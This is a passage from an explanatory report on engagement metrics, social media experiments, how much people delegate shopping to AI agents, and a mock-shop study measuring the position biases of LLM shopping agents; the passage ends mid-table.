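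Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors at least two releases of the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, after steps to protect privacy. Google does not have to share the models themselves. In May 2026 he refused to suspend this requirement while Google appealed, because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do. According to MLex (2026), Google can ask for a suspension again before any competitor gets access.

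Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government defends the finding but objects to Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

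### Experiments on visitors

A log records what people did with the page they saw, but not what they would have done with a different one. To find that out, websites run A/B tests, in which the site sends each visitor at random to one of two versions of a page and compares what the two groups do.

Suppose a shop is deciding whether to print noise ratings next to its prices. It randomly assigns 10,000 visitors to the old page and another 10,000 to the new one. On the old page 400 visitors buy a machine, and on the new page 460 do. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so the difference should come from either the ratings or luck. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of how much such a gap would vary by chance) of about 0.29 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 1.2 points,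 so the shop has fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that the ratings help.

A smaller shop with 1,000 visitors to each page might get 40 buyers on one and 46 on the other. These are the same rates as before, but the standard error of the 0.6-point difference is now about 0.9 points, so the shop has learned very little. Large sites can therefore act on small differences in behaviour that small sites cannot detect, which gives large sites an advantage much like Google's.

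If the new page does better, the shop adopts it and tests another change. After a few hundred tests, the page has a design that no single person planned. Hayek remarked that people guided by prices usually don't know why they are made to do what they do. Similarly, most visitors to the shop's page don't know that they are guiding its design.

Customers' choices guide a shop towards whatever it decides to count. Suppose the old page brings 400 orders and 20 returns, while the new page brings 460 orders and 90 returns, perhaps because the ratings were too optimistic. The old page then leaves 380 lasting sales and the new one 370. A shop that counts orders would adopt the new page, while one that subtracts returns would have no reason to. Shops eventually learn about returns, but a site that chooses its designs by clicks or viewing time may never learn that its visitors regret the time they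 spent.

### Counting heads

Even a perfectly corrected count of visits measures only how many people chose something, not how much they cared. Peter Steiner, an American economist, used a 1952 model of radio broadcasting to show how this limitation can affect the choice of programmes.

In the model, stations earn money from advertising in proportion to their audience, and stations that broadcast the same type of programme share its audience equally. Suppose 80 people will listen only to type A and 15 only to type B. The first station chooses A and gets 80 listeners. A second station could get 40 listeners with A or 15 with B, so it also chooses A. A third gets about 27 with A, a fourth gets 20 and a fifth gets 16, all more than 15. A sixth would get only about 13 with A, so it chooses B. Five stations therefore broadcast A before any broadcasts B, and four of those five add no new listeners.

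A single owner of all the stations would instead put B on the second station and reach all 95 people, because a second station with type A would only take listeners from the first. In this case, competition between stations, which consumer sovereignty usually relies on, gives the minority less than a monopoly would. But Jack Beebe's 1977 extension of the model showed that whether monopoly or competition does better depends on how tastes are distributed and how many channels there are. For instance, if listeners will accept a second choice, a monopolist may save money by broadcasting one programme that everyone tolerates but few people love.

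The web has room for far more than six stations, and a page for 15 people can survive if it is cheap enough to make. But the top of a results page is still scarce, for the reason Simon gave. Suppose 95 people search for "best washing machine": 80 want a large family machine and 15 want a narrow one for a small flat. If each person clicks one suitable guide and the search engine ranks guides by clicks alone, five guides to family machines can each get 16 clicks and fill the first five places. Unlike Steiner's listeners, the person in the flat can search again, for "narrow washing machine".

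More channels don't guarantee better programmes either. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?* models television broadcasters that choose the type and quality of their programmes but don't compete on price. The model implies that programmes may be worse with more competitors, which is plausible when each broadcaster has a smaller share of the audience to pay for its programmes.

Suppose each of the 80 people who like A would pay £1 for it, and each of the 15 who like B would pay £10. A is then worth £80 to its listeners and B is worth £150. A station that could charge these prices would start with B, but a station funded by advertising would still start with A because it earns the same from every listener. Subscriptions and purchases can show how much people value something, although they also give more weight to people with more money. A website might instead try to infer this from how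 long people stay or how often they return, but someone who cares a great deal about a question may leave as soon as she has the answer.

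## Why engagement was already a poor measure of wellbeing

A search engine can learn which pages people choose by correcting click counts for each page's position in the results, but people sometimes regret their choices. Every engagement metric has this problem. These metrics measure behaviour such as clicks, likes or viewing time, and sites use them to rank or reward content. Most of the evidence comes from social media, where companies pick each person's next post or video largely by predicting what that person will engage with.

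### From clicks to viewing time to surveys

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Suppose good videos about repairing washing machines usually get more clicks than bad ones, so clicks are a fair guide to quality. If a site starts to reward clicks, the makers of bad videos learn that a picture of a flooded kitchen attracts as many clicks as good advice and takes less work. Clicks go up, but they are no longer a good guide to the quality of the advice.

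In early 2011, YouTube's search and recommendations team cared about views above all else. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views soared. The team then noticed that people often hopped quickly between videos instead of watching long ones to the end. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people spent more time watching. It explained that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, for example with thumbnails showing cleavage. After making the same change to search, YouTube reported less clicking and more watching.

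Viewing time is harder to inflate, because a viewer who feels tricked will leave. But a video can hold people by making them angry, or by promising an answer that comes only at the end. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube objected to its focus on viewing time, and that the company was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work. The choice of measure also affected employees, because YouTube used such metrics to decide their pay.

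YouTube also surveys its viewers. According to PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, said that viewers had complained in surveys about seeing the same recommendation too often, and that his team had tested hard limits on repetition. Viewing time alone might not have revealed this complaint. Surveys are still open to Goodhart's law. Few people answer them, so a site that wants a survey score for every video has to predict most of the answers. If it then promotes the videos with the highest predicted scores, it will tend to pick those it has overestimated.

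### A person with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a platform that wanted only to make people happy could go wrong by maximising engagement. It gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

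Their model divides a person into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and whose preferences count as the person's real ones. A visit to a platform works like this:

1. The reflective self decides whether to visit, based on how worthwhile a visit is on average.
2. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average. It also costs her *W*, the value of what she could have done with the time instead.
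3. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self wants to continue. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her.
4. Each item has a probability *p* of tempting the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one. She can leave only after an item that doesn't tempt her.

On average the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items, and the impulsive self then keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives:

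length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

For example, let *W* be 1, *v* be 1.4 and *q* be 0.9. She wants ten items, and each leaves her 0.4 better off than she would be elsewhere, so a visit without temptation is worth 4. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more tempting.

| Chance that an item tempts her (*p*) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Length of visit | Value of visit |
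|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 (a visit would be worth −5) |

A platform that measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement up to 14 items, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. If visits got any longer, she would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare her to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

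Longer visits can also be a good sign. If better content kept the reflective self interested for 13 items and nothing tempted the user to stay longer, the visit would be worth 5.2, while the 13-item visit in the table is worth only 1. Tempting content isn't always bad either. If the more tempting items were also better, so that *v* rose from 1.4 to 1.6 as *p* rose from 0 to 0.5, the visit would grow from 10 items to 11 and its value from 4 to 5.

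Return visits might help a platform tell these cases apart, since the reflective self decides whether to come back. But people also come back out of habit, which the model leaves out.

### Evidence from social media

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but finding out how often they do requires evidence. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

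Overall, people preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. In Twitter's own experiments, however, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. The study is therefore good evidence that time spent is a poor guide to which political tweets people want. It doesn't show that the algorithm did worse overall, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

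There is also evidence that people mean it when they say they want to use social media less. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied how about 2,000 American adults with Android phones used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a random group of participants set daily time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

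The researchers also offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. This suggests that using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, so a lapse in self-control also raises later use. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 22 minutes, which was measured directly, this estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. Even if the higher estimate is right, more than two-thirds of the time people spent on these apps was not due to poor self-control.

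Other experiments have tested whether people feel better without social media. In a study published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants who left reported wellbeing about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version run before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

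The people who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the middle of the range past about 2% of other people. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which could more easily be due to chance given how many outcomes the researchers tested. Most of the time saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time saved by leaving Instagram, went to other phone apps, so the experiment mainly compares these platforms with other apps rather than with life offline. Reason (2025) also reports criticisms that the survey questions were not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety and that fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. The results give little support to the idea that heavy use shows how much Facebook improves people's mood, though they also count against the idea that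 it makes the average adult miserable.

In these experiments, a person leaves while most of her friends stay. Felton (2026) argues that such trials cannot measure the effect of nearly everyone joining, which is what worries critics of social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, came closer by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on several ways of giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students' answers could affect what they were paid or had to do. The table shows the average answers of each platform's users.

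| What the student would give up | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account, while others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Her own account, after the researchers have asked other participating students to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Her own account and those of all participating students at her university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By Bursztyn and colleagues' definitions, the $79 gap between the first and last answers for TikTok is the average cost of being left out while others use it. They call this a product market trap, in which each student is better off joining if the others have joined, but many would prefer that nobody had. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. The researchers repeated the exercise with navigation apps, and people put a high positive value on them, so the result doesn't seem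 to come from a general dislike of technology or from the wording of the questions.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Participants thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening, and students may care more than other adults about what their friends do online. The answers also varied with the form of the question. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% put a negative value on it when money was involved. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher of the two figures, 57%.

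Still, the finding is a more serious problem for revealed preference than the two-selves model is, because it doesn't require anyone to be impulsive. A student who thinks carefully about her choice may still join a platform she wishes did not exist. The finding is also a modern example of Galbraith's complaint that production can create the wants it satisfies.

### A field trial and a jury verdict

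*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to engagement-based ranking on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension rearranged people's feeds, for example by promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but wellbeing did not change, and participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences. They spent about 0.4 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.3 minutes more on X.

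The trial suggests that a platform can change its ranking without losing much engagement. It is weaker evidence about whether ranking affects wellbeing, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most of the rankings were designed to reduce political hostility rather than to follow each person's own wishes. Nearly all of this research also comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans for a trial in a wider range of countries.

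Courts have begun to consider whether companies are responsible for designs that people find hard to resist. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict was for $6 million (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and in June the judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta and then YouTube appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

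According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury decided that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. A verdict about one person cannot show how a platform affects its average user. But if the verdict survives the appeals, it will give companies a financial reason to care about harms that engagement metrics miss or even count as successes.

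### What engagement gets right

Engagement still helps sites filter out much of the content that nobody wants. Most people don't open pages of gibberish or stay on pages that fail to load, and a site that ignored their behaviour would need another way to find these pages. Behaviour also helps sites match people with things they like. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings benefited shoppers substantially compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers, although some gained much more than others. In Milli and colleagues' study, people also liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than the latest ones. So engagement is a better guide to which content people want than to how much of it they should get.

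Asking people directly has problems of its own. Many people don't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low participation in a news recommender's weekly surveys, despite efforts to keep them short. It still considers surveys essential, because many readers of the recommender's newsletter only skim the headlines, so their clicks reveal little about whether they are satisfied. People may also give the answer they think they ought to give, such as that they want more documentaries, because answering doesn't commit them to watching any.

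Ranking posts by what people sincerely say they want can still have unwelcome effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets this way, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find more civil posts from opponents.

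### How an agent could do better than clicks

Clicks and viewing time are flawed signals of wellbeing, so reproducing a person's clicks is not a sufficient test of an AI agent. An agent that follows her considered wishes could serve her better than her own clicks do. She can tell it that she wants ten minutes of local news and no celebrity gossip before any headline tempts her.

The time limits in *Digital Addiction* were a simple version of this, since people set a rule in a calm moment and software enforced it later. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), researchers have also used language models to let people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. These approaches don't have to discard engagement data. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers took tweets from each participant's ordinary Twitter feed, which already reflected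 the interests shown by their behaviour, and reordered them by the participant's stated values.

In the two-selves example, an agent could end the visit when the reflective self has had enough. With *p* at 0.75, the visit would shrink from 13 items to 10 and its value would rise from 1 to 4. The platform would see the 23% fall in engagement but not the rise in value, and might respond by trying to win the lost time back.

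The benefit also depends on how the agent learns what its user wants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning browser plug-in that reordered content using only a person's past activity would face the same problem as the platform. An agent trained on a user's clicks could also mistake her impulses for her wishes, and then act on them for her. Her instructions may be incomplete or out of date, and agents have measurable biases of their own.

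One person's agent also can't free her from a product market trap. It could keep a student off TikTok, but if her friends stayed, she would still be left out and might, on reflection, want to go back. Many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted everyone to leave together, which would require the students or their agents to coordinate.

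## How much reading and buying AI agents do today

AI agents can change the signals that people send to markets only if people delegate to them, and in late 2026 people delegate some steps far more than others. Software makes more than half of the web's page requests, and many shoppers use AI to compare products or say they plan to, but agents place only a tiny fraction of orders.

### Paying

The payments company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same days in 2025, it processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) gives these figures, citing a New York Times report of 1 December. They imply that agents handled about 0.05% of the money Stripe processed, or slightly less if Stripe's total grew during the year.

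The comparison is rough because the $20 million comes from Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which can also pay shops outside Stripe's network, so some of it may not belong in the $40 billion. The $20 million also excludes agents that pay by other means. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that Link served about 200 agents, including Meta's Muse, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use it for agent purchases. However, Yang, in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, describes Stripe as a leader in how agents pay. Even if nine-tenths of agent spending had happened outside Link, the total would have been $200 million, or 0.5% of what Stripe processed.

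The number of agents on Link nearly tripled in roughly a month, from about 70 in September. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping a "three-month-old technology" and said that people who try it seem to come back. Brian Stempeck, whose startup Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing. The agents' share of payments would have to double between six and seven times to reach 5%. The research company Forrester expects most people to remain casual users of AI tools in 2027. *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (Silberstein, 2026) reports that the group Forrester thinks will move towards autonomous agents made up 5% of the participants in its study.

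The Stripe total counts payments, which are easier to measure than choices. Muse asks its user to approve each purchase, and the user may have picked the product before asking Muse to buy it. The total leaves out people who let an assistant pick a washing machine and then pay for it themselves. People may therefore delegate choices much more often than payments.

Polls suggest one reason payment lags behind. In May 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed 2,065 American consumers for Visa (2026). Bacudo (2026) reports in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* that 72% had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle a payment for them. When the question named Visa as the company managing the transaction, 61% said they would trust it. Visa has an interest in this result, but about 1,030 people answered the question for each brand, so chance cannot explain the 38-point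 gap.

The gap suggests that many people worry more about fraud and who would bear the loss than about the agent's judgement. If so, delegated payment could spread once card companies offer enough protection, even if agents get no better at choosing. Companies are already building such arrangements. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a wallet that OpenAI introduced in November. The wallet connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

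### Comparing

Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that people were adopting AI for shopping. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) contrasts this with payments. It is harder to say how many people have adopted AI for shopping. Wahba's article says 54% of adults have used it for at least one shopping task, compared with the 23% who trust it with payments.

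The two numbers may come from different surveys. Morning Consult polled more than 1,000 American adults for Visa about the 2026 holidays. In that poll, 54% were comfortable letting AI suggest gift ideas and 61% were comfortable letting it compare prices, according to Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?* (2026). If this poll is the source of the 54% figure, that figure measures willingness to use AI, not actual use.

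Polls about people's plans for the 2026 holidays disagree widely:

- The National Retail Federation, an American trade group, found that 59% of shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend, as Bisaha (2026) reports in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*.
- YouGov found that 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use it for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to NewsRadio 1360 KKTX's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026).
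- Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use it for holiday shopping at all, a result that Sataua (2026) describes in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*.

The disagreement probably comes partly from different ideas of what "using AI" means. Someone shopping for a toaster who reads an AI answer at the top of the search results could reasonably say they had or hadn't used AI.

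Traffic records, which don't depend on anyone's memory or intentions, give a much lower figure. The consulting firm Bain analysed data from the web-traffic company Similarweb and found in November 2026 that AI assistants supplied less than 1% of visits to retailers' sites. Wahba cites an Emarketer finding that visits from AI to American retail sites rose 393% in a year, and Marketplace reports early holiday data from Adobe showing a rise of more than 150%. AI's share of visits can still be small after such growth, since a shop that got 0.2% of its visits from AI would get only about 1% after a rise of 393%.

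Estimates of AI's influence on sales are far higher. Salesforce, a business software company, estimated that AI and agents influenced about 20% of online spending worldwide in the 2025 holiday season, or $262 billion of $1.29 trillion. For Black Friday alone, Salesforce's estimate was 18%, or $14.2 billion of $79 billion, according to PaymentsJournal's *Agentic AI Turned a Corner on Black Friday*.

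Visits from AI assistants cannot account for most of this. PaymentsJournal also reports that shoppers who came from an assistant were 38% more likely to buy. If assistants sent one visitor in 100, and those visitors were 38% more likely to buy than the rest, those visitors would place about 1.4% of orders. Salesforce found that shoppers from AI channels bought about nine times as often as those from social media. Even if that one visitor in 100 bought nine times as often as everyone else, visitors from assistants would place only about 8% of orders.

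The rest of the 20% must come from AI that leaves no referral. A shopper may use an AI tool on the shop's own site, or ask an assistant for advice and then type in the shop's address. The estimate may also include people who would have bought the same product without any help. State of AI's *Agentic commerce* distinguishes influence, where a model helped someone decide, from agentic checkout, where the agent completed the purchase. It calls influence mainstream and agentic checkout a sliver of transactions.

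Retailers' own assistants seem to account for much of the influence. Wahba cites a report by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales last year, which is 2% of Amazon's business and an average of $33 million a day. Agents using Stripe placed orders worth about $5 million a day over four of the busiest shopping days of the year.

It is hard to know how many of Amazon's sales were additional. Walmart reports that people who use its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than the average customer, but people with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help. A retailer could measure the additional sales with an A/B test of its assistant.

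These assistants affect feedback signals differently than an outside agent such as Muse does. A shopper who asks Sparky about washing machines is still on Walmart's site, so Walmart can learn from her questions and from what she looks at, but the reviewer whose guide she might have read gets nothing. The shop also decides how its assistant works, and has a reason to make it favour high-margin products.

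### Reading

Automated programs, or bots, now request more web pages than people do. Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to millions of websites, found that bots made 57.5% of page requests in June 2026. Thales, a French technology group, put bots' share of traffic at 53% in its 2026 report and thinks bots overtook people in 2023. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that the companies disagree partly because there is no standard way to measure bot traffic and no company sees the whole web.

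Neither figure measures how much agents read. Headline shares like these combine several kinds of software, most of which have little to do with what any person wants at that moment.

| Kind of automated traffic | Why it requests a page | What the request shows about people's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | To collect text for training an AI model | Almost nothing |
| Search indexer | To keep a search engine's copy of the page up to date | Little, though it may return more often to popular pages |
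| Fetch made for a user | Because someone has just asked a question or set a task | Somebody wanted something like this, but software picked the page |
| Malicious bot | To try stolen passwords, for example, or to click on advertisements fraudulently | Nothing |

Only the third kind carries a person's request to the site. HUMAN Security, another security company, partly breaks down the traffic that AI systems generate. Training crawlers made up 67.5% of it, though their share was falling. The other 32.5% includes both scrapers and agents that click links and fill in forms, so these agents make up less than a third of AI traffic, which is itself only one part of bot traffic.

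HUMAN also found that traffic from these agents grew 7,851% in a year, to almost 80 times its earlier level. That growth rate doesn't show how large their share of traffic is. If agents had made one in every 100,000 requests at the start of the year, and other traffic had stayed the same, they would have made about 80 in every 100,000, or 0.08%, by the end.

The measurements have errors in both directions. Detection systems recognise software that identifies itself or behaves in a known way, so they often miss agents that browse like people. They also mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov describes a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems partly blocked between 7% and 15% of genuine traffic.

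Even an exact count of requests would overstate how much of the economy agents handle, because one question can lead an agent to fetch many pages. Suppose 100 people each buy a washing machine. Ninety-five of them shop for themselves and open seven pages each, making 665 requests. The other five use agents, which open 60 pages each to check prices, reviews and delivery dates, making 300 requests. Agents then make 31% of the requests but only 5% of the purchases, or none if the five users place the orders themselves.

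A count of requests can also understate how much people rely on AI. A company may copy a buying guide once and use it to answer thousands of questions, but the reviewer's server would record only one request. Request counts are a poor measure of both AI's influence on readers and its share of spending.

Estimates of the economic value AI agents produce are small but very uncertain. The research firm PitchBook estimates that agents do about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to them, or about $200 billion. The startup Forsy estimates that agents produce $36 billion of economic value a year. Both estimates cover far more than shopping. PitchBook's analyst also told Osmonbekov that agents cannot participate fully in the online economy until companies settle how agents pay and who is liable for agents' mistakes.

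### What live markets can test so far

These figures affect what evidence is available for each part of the argument about attention. Enough people now get answers from AI that publishers can look for the effects in their own visits and income. Retailers can test their assistants on real customers, and Amazon's assistant accounts for enough sales to make even modest effects visible.

Agents make enough live purchases to show how they choose. If the average order through Stripe was $100, the $20 million came from 200,000 orders. But most of these records are held by the companies that run the agents and process the payments, and those companies would also need to know what each user asked for. Outside researchers have therefore relied mainly on experiments in simulated shops. Early users may also be unusual. Forrester's small group of pioneers is mainly Generation Z, for example, so their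 purchases may not be a good guide to what happens when older shoppers start using agents.

Current sales data cannot test the largest claim, which is that producers will drift away from what people want once agents do the choosing. Suppose shoppers buy 100,000 washing machines a year, and people choose a quiet one 30% of the time. If agents made 0.05% of the purchases and chose quiet machines twice as often as people do, sales of quiet machines would rise from 30,000 to 30,015. Chance alone would typically change the figure by about 145, so no manufacturer would notice the difference or redesign a machine because of it. For now, evidence for or against the claim has to come from models, experiments and comparisons with other markets.

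## Whether an agent's choice carries its user's preferences

Producers can learn what people want from an agent's order only to the extent that the agent chose as its user would have. Legal scholars Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) studied this problem years before today's agents existed. They used the title of their paper, *Algorithmic Consumers*, as the name for software that uses data to predict what someone wants, then picks a product, negotiates, orders and pays. Such programs might also negotiate jointly to get better terms from sellers. Samsung already sold a simple example, a washing machine that could order and pay for its own detergent and then notify its owner.

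Gal and Elkin-Koren expected the software to decide faster than a person could and to consider more, including contract terms that almost nobody reads. They also expected it to make searching and ordering cheaper and to resist some of the tricks that work on people, such as putting chocolate next to the till.

They also expected harms. Someone who delegates a purchase chooses the algorithm that selects the product, not the product itself. She could keep some control by setting the algorithm's rules, but they expected most people to accept its choices without checking them, as people do with online contracts. The software's owner could steer her purchases, and a security failure could expose her data.

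The agent might also get her preferences wrong and then repeat the mistake. Suppose it buys salmon cat food once because the shop has run out of chicken. If it treats its own order as evidence of what she likes, it may buy salmon again next month, and each purchase will make salmon look more like her usual choice.

### What users leave unsaid

A user can tell an agent far more in ordinary language than she could tell a shop's website through fixed filters. Shahidi and colleagues note that she still cannot fully state what she wants, and that the agent may misread what she does state.

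These limits matter more when a user cares about more things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can explain how she would trade one for the other. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and small errors in what she reports can add up. Ranking all the options by comparing every pair is also impractical, since a catalogue of 1,000 films would require 499,500 comparisons.

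The woman whose washing machine broke down asked her agent for a quiet one that costs less than £500, fits a 60 cm gap and arrives by Friday. Suppose twelve machines meet these requirements but differ in energy use, spin speed and ease of repair, which she didn't mention. The agent passes on her stated preferences when it rules out the other machines, but those preferences don't determine which of the twelve it picks. Unless it asks her or knows something else about her, it chooses according to its model's defaults, the tendencies that the model acquired in training.

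An agent's defaults are often harmless. A user buying a washing machine may not care about spin speed, and a human sales assistant would also use some judgement. Defaults matter when the user would have cared if asked, and they matter more to producers when many people use the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 people buy washing machines through agents that use the same model, and 600 would prefer a machine that saves energy while 400 would prefer one with a fast cycle. Only 300 mention their preference, 180 for low energy use and 120 for a fast cycle, and their agents follow it. If the model's default is to save energy, the other 700 users also get energy-saving machines. The manufacturer sees 880 orders for energy-saving machines and may conclude that 88% of buyers want them, when the true figure is 60%.

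### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop, ACES, to measure such defaults. Each page showed eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, fitness watches and washing machines. An agent received a screenshot of the page and a prompt saying that the shopper had no particular requirements. It had to choose something to suit a typical person.

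The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. For each category the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also gave some products a tag reading "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", or a warning that few were left. Because the positions were random, any tendency for products to sell better at the top was due to position.

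To separate these influences, the researchers used a conditional logit model, a standard way of analysing choices from a fixed set of options. It gives each product a score:

score = position effect + tag effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The last term covers whatever stays the same from page to page, such as the brand. The model then assumes that some random variation affects each score and that the agent picks the product with the highest total. For the usual type of random variation, this gives:

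chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) for all eight products

A product that scores 1 point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The researchers estimated the effects and weights that best fitted the agents' choices.

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to a product's score. Relative to the fourth column, the first added 1.122, the second added 0.019 and the third subtracted 0.013. If the eight products were identical, the top left one would score 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167 and the bottom right one would score 0. The probability of choosing a product is proportional to e^score, which is about 8.73 for the top left product and 1 for the bottom right. These values add up to about 23.4 across all eight products, so GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product 8.73 / 23.4 = 37% of the time and the bottom right product 1 / 23.4 =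 4% of the time. An agent that ignored position would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

The same calculation for all three models gives different patterns:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
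| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
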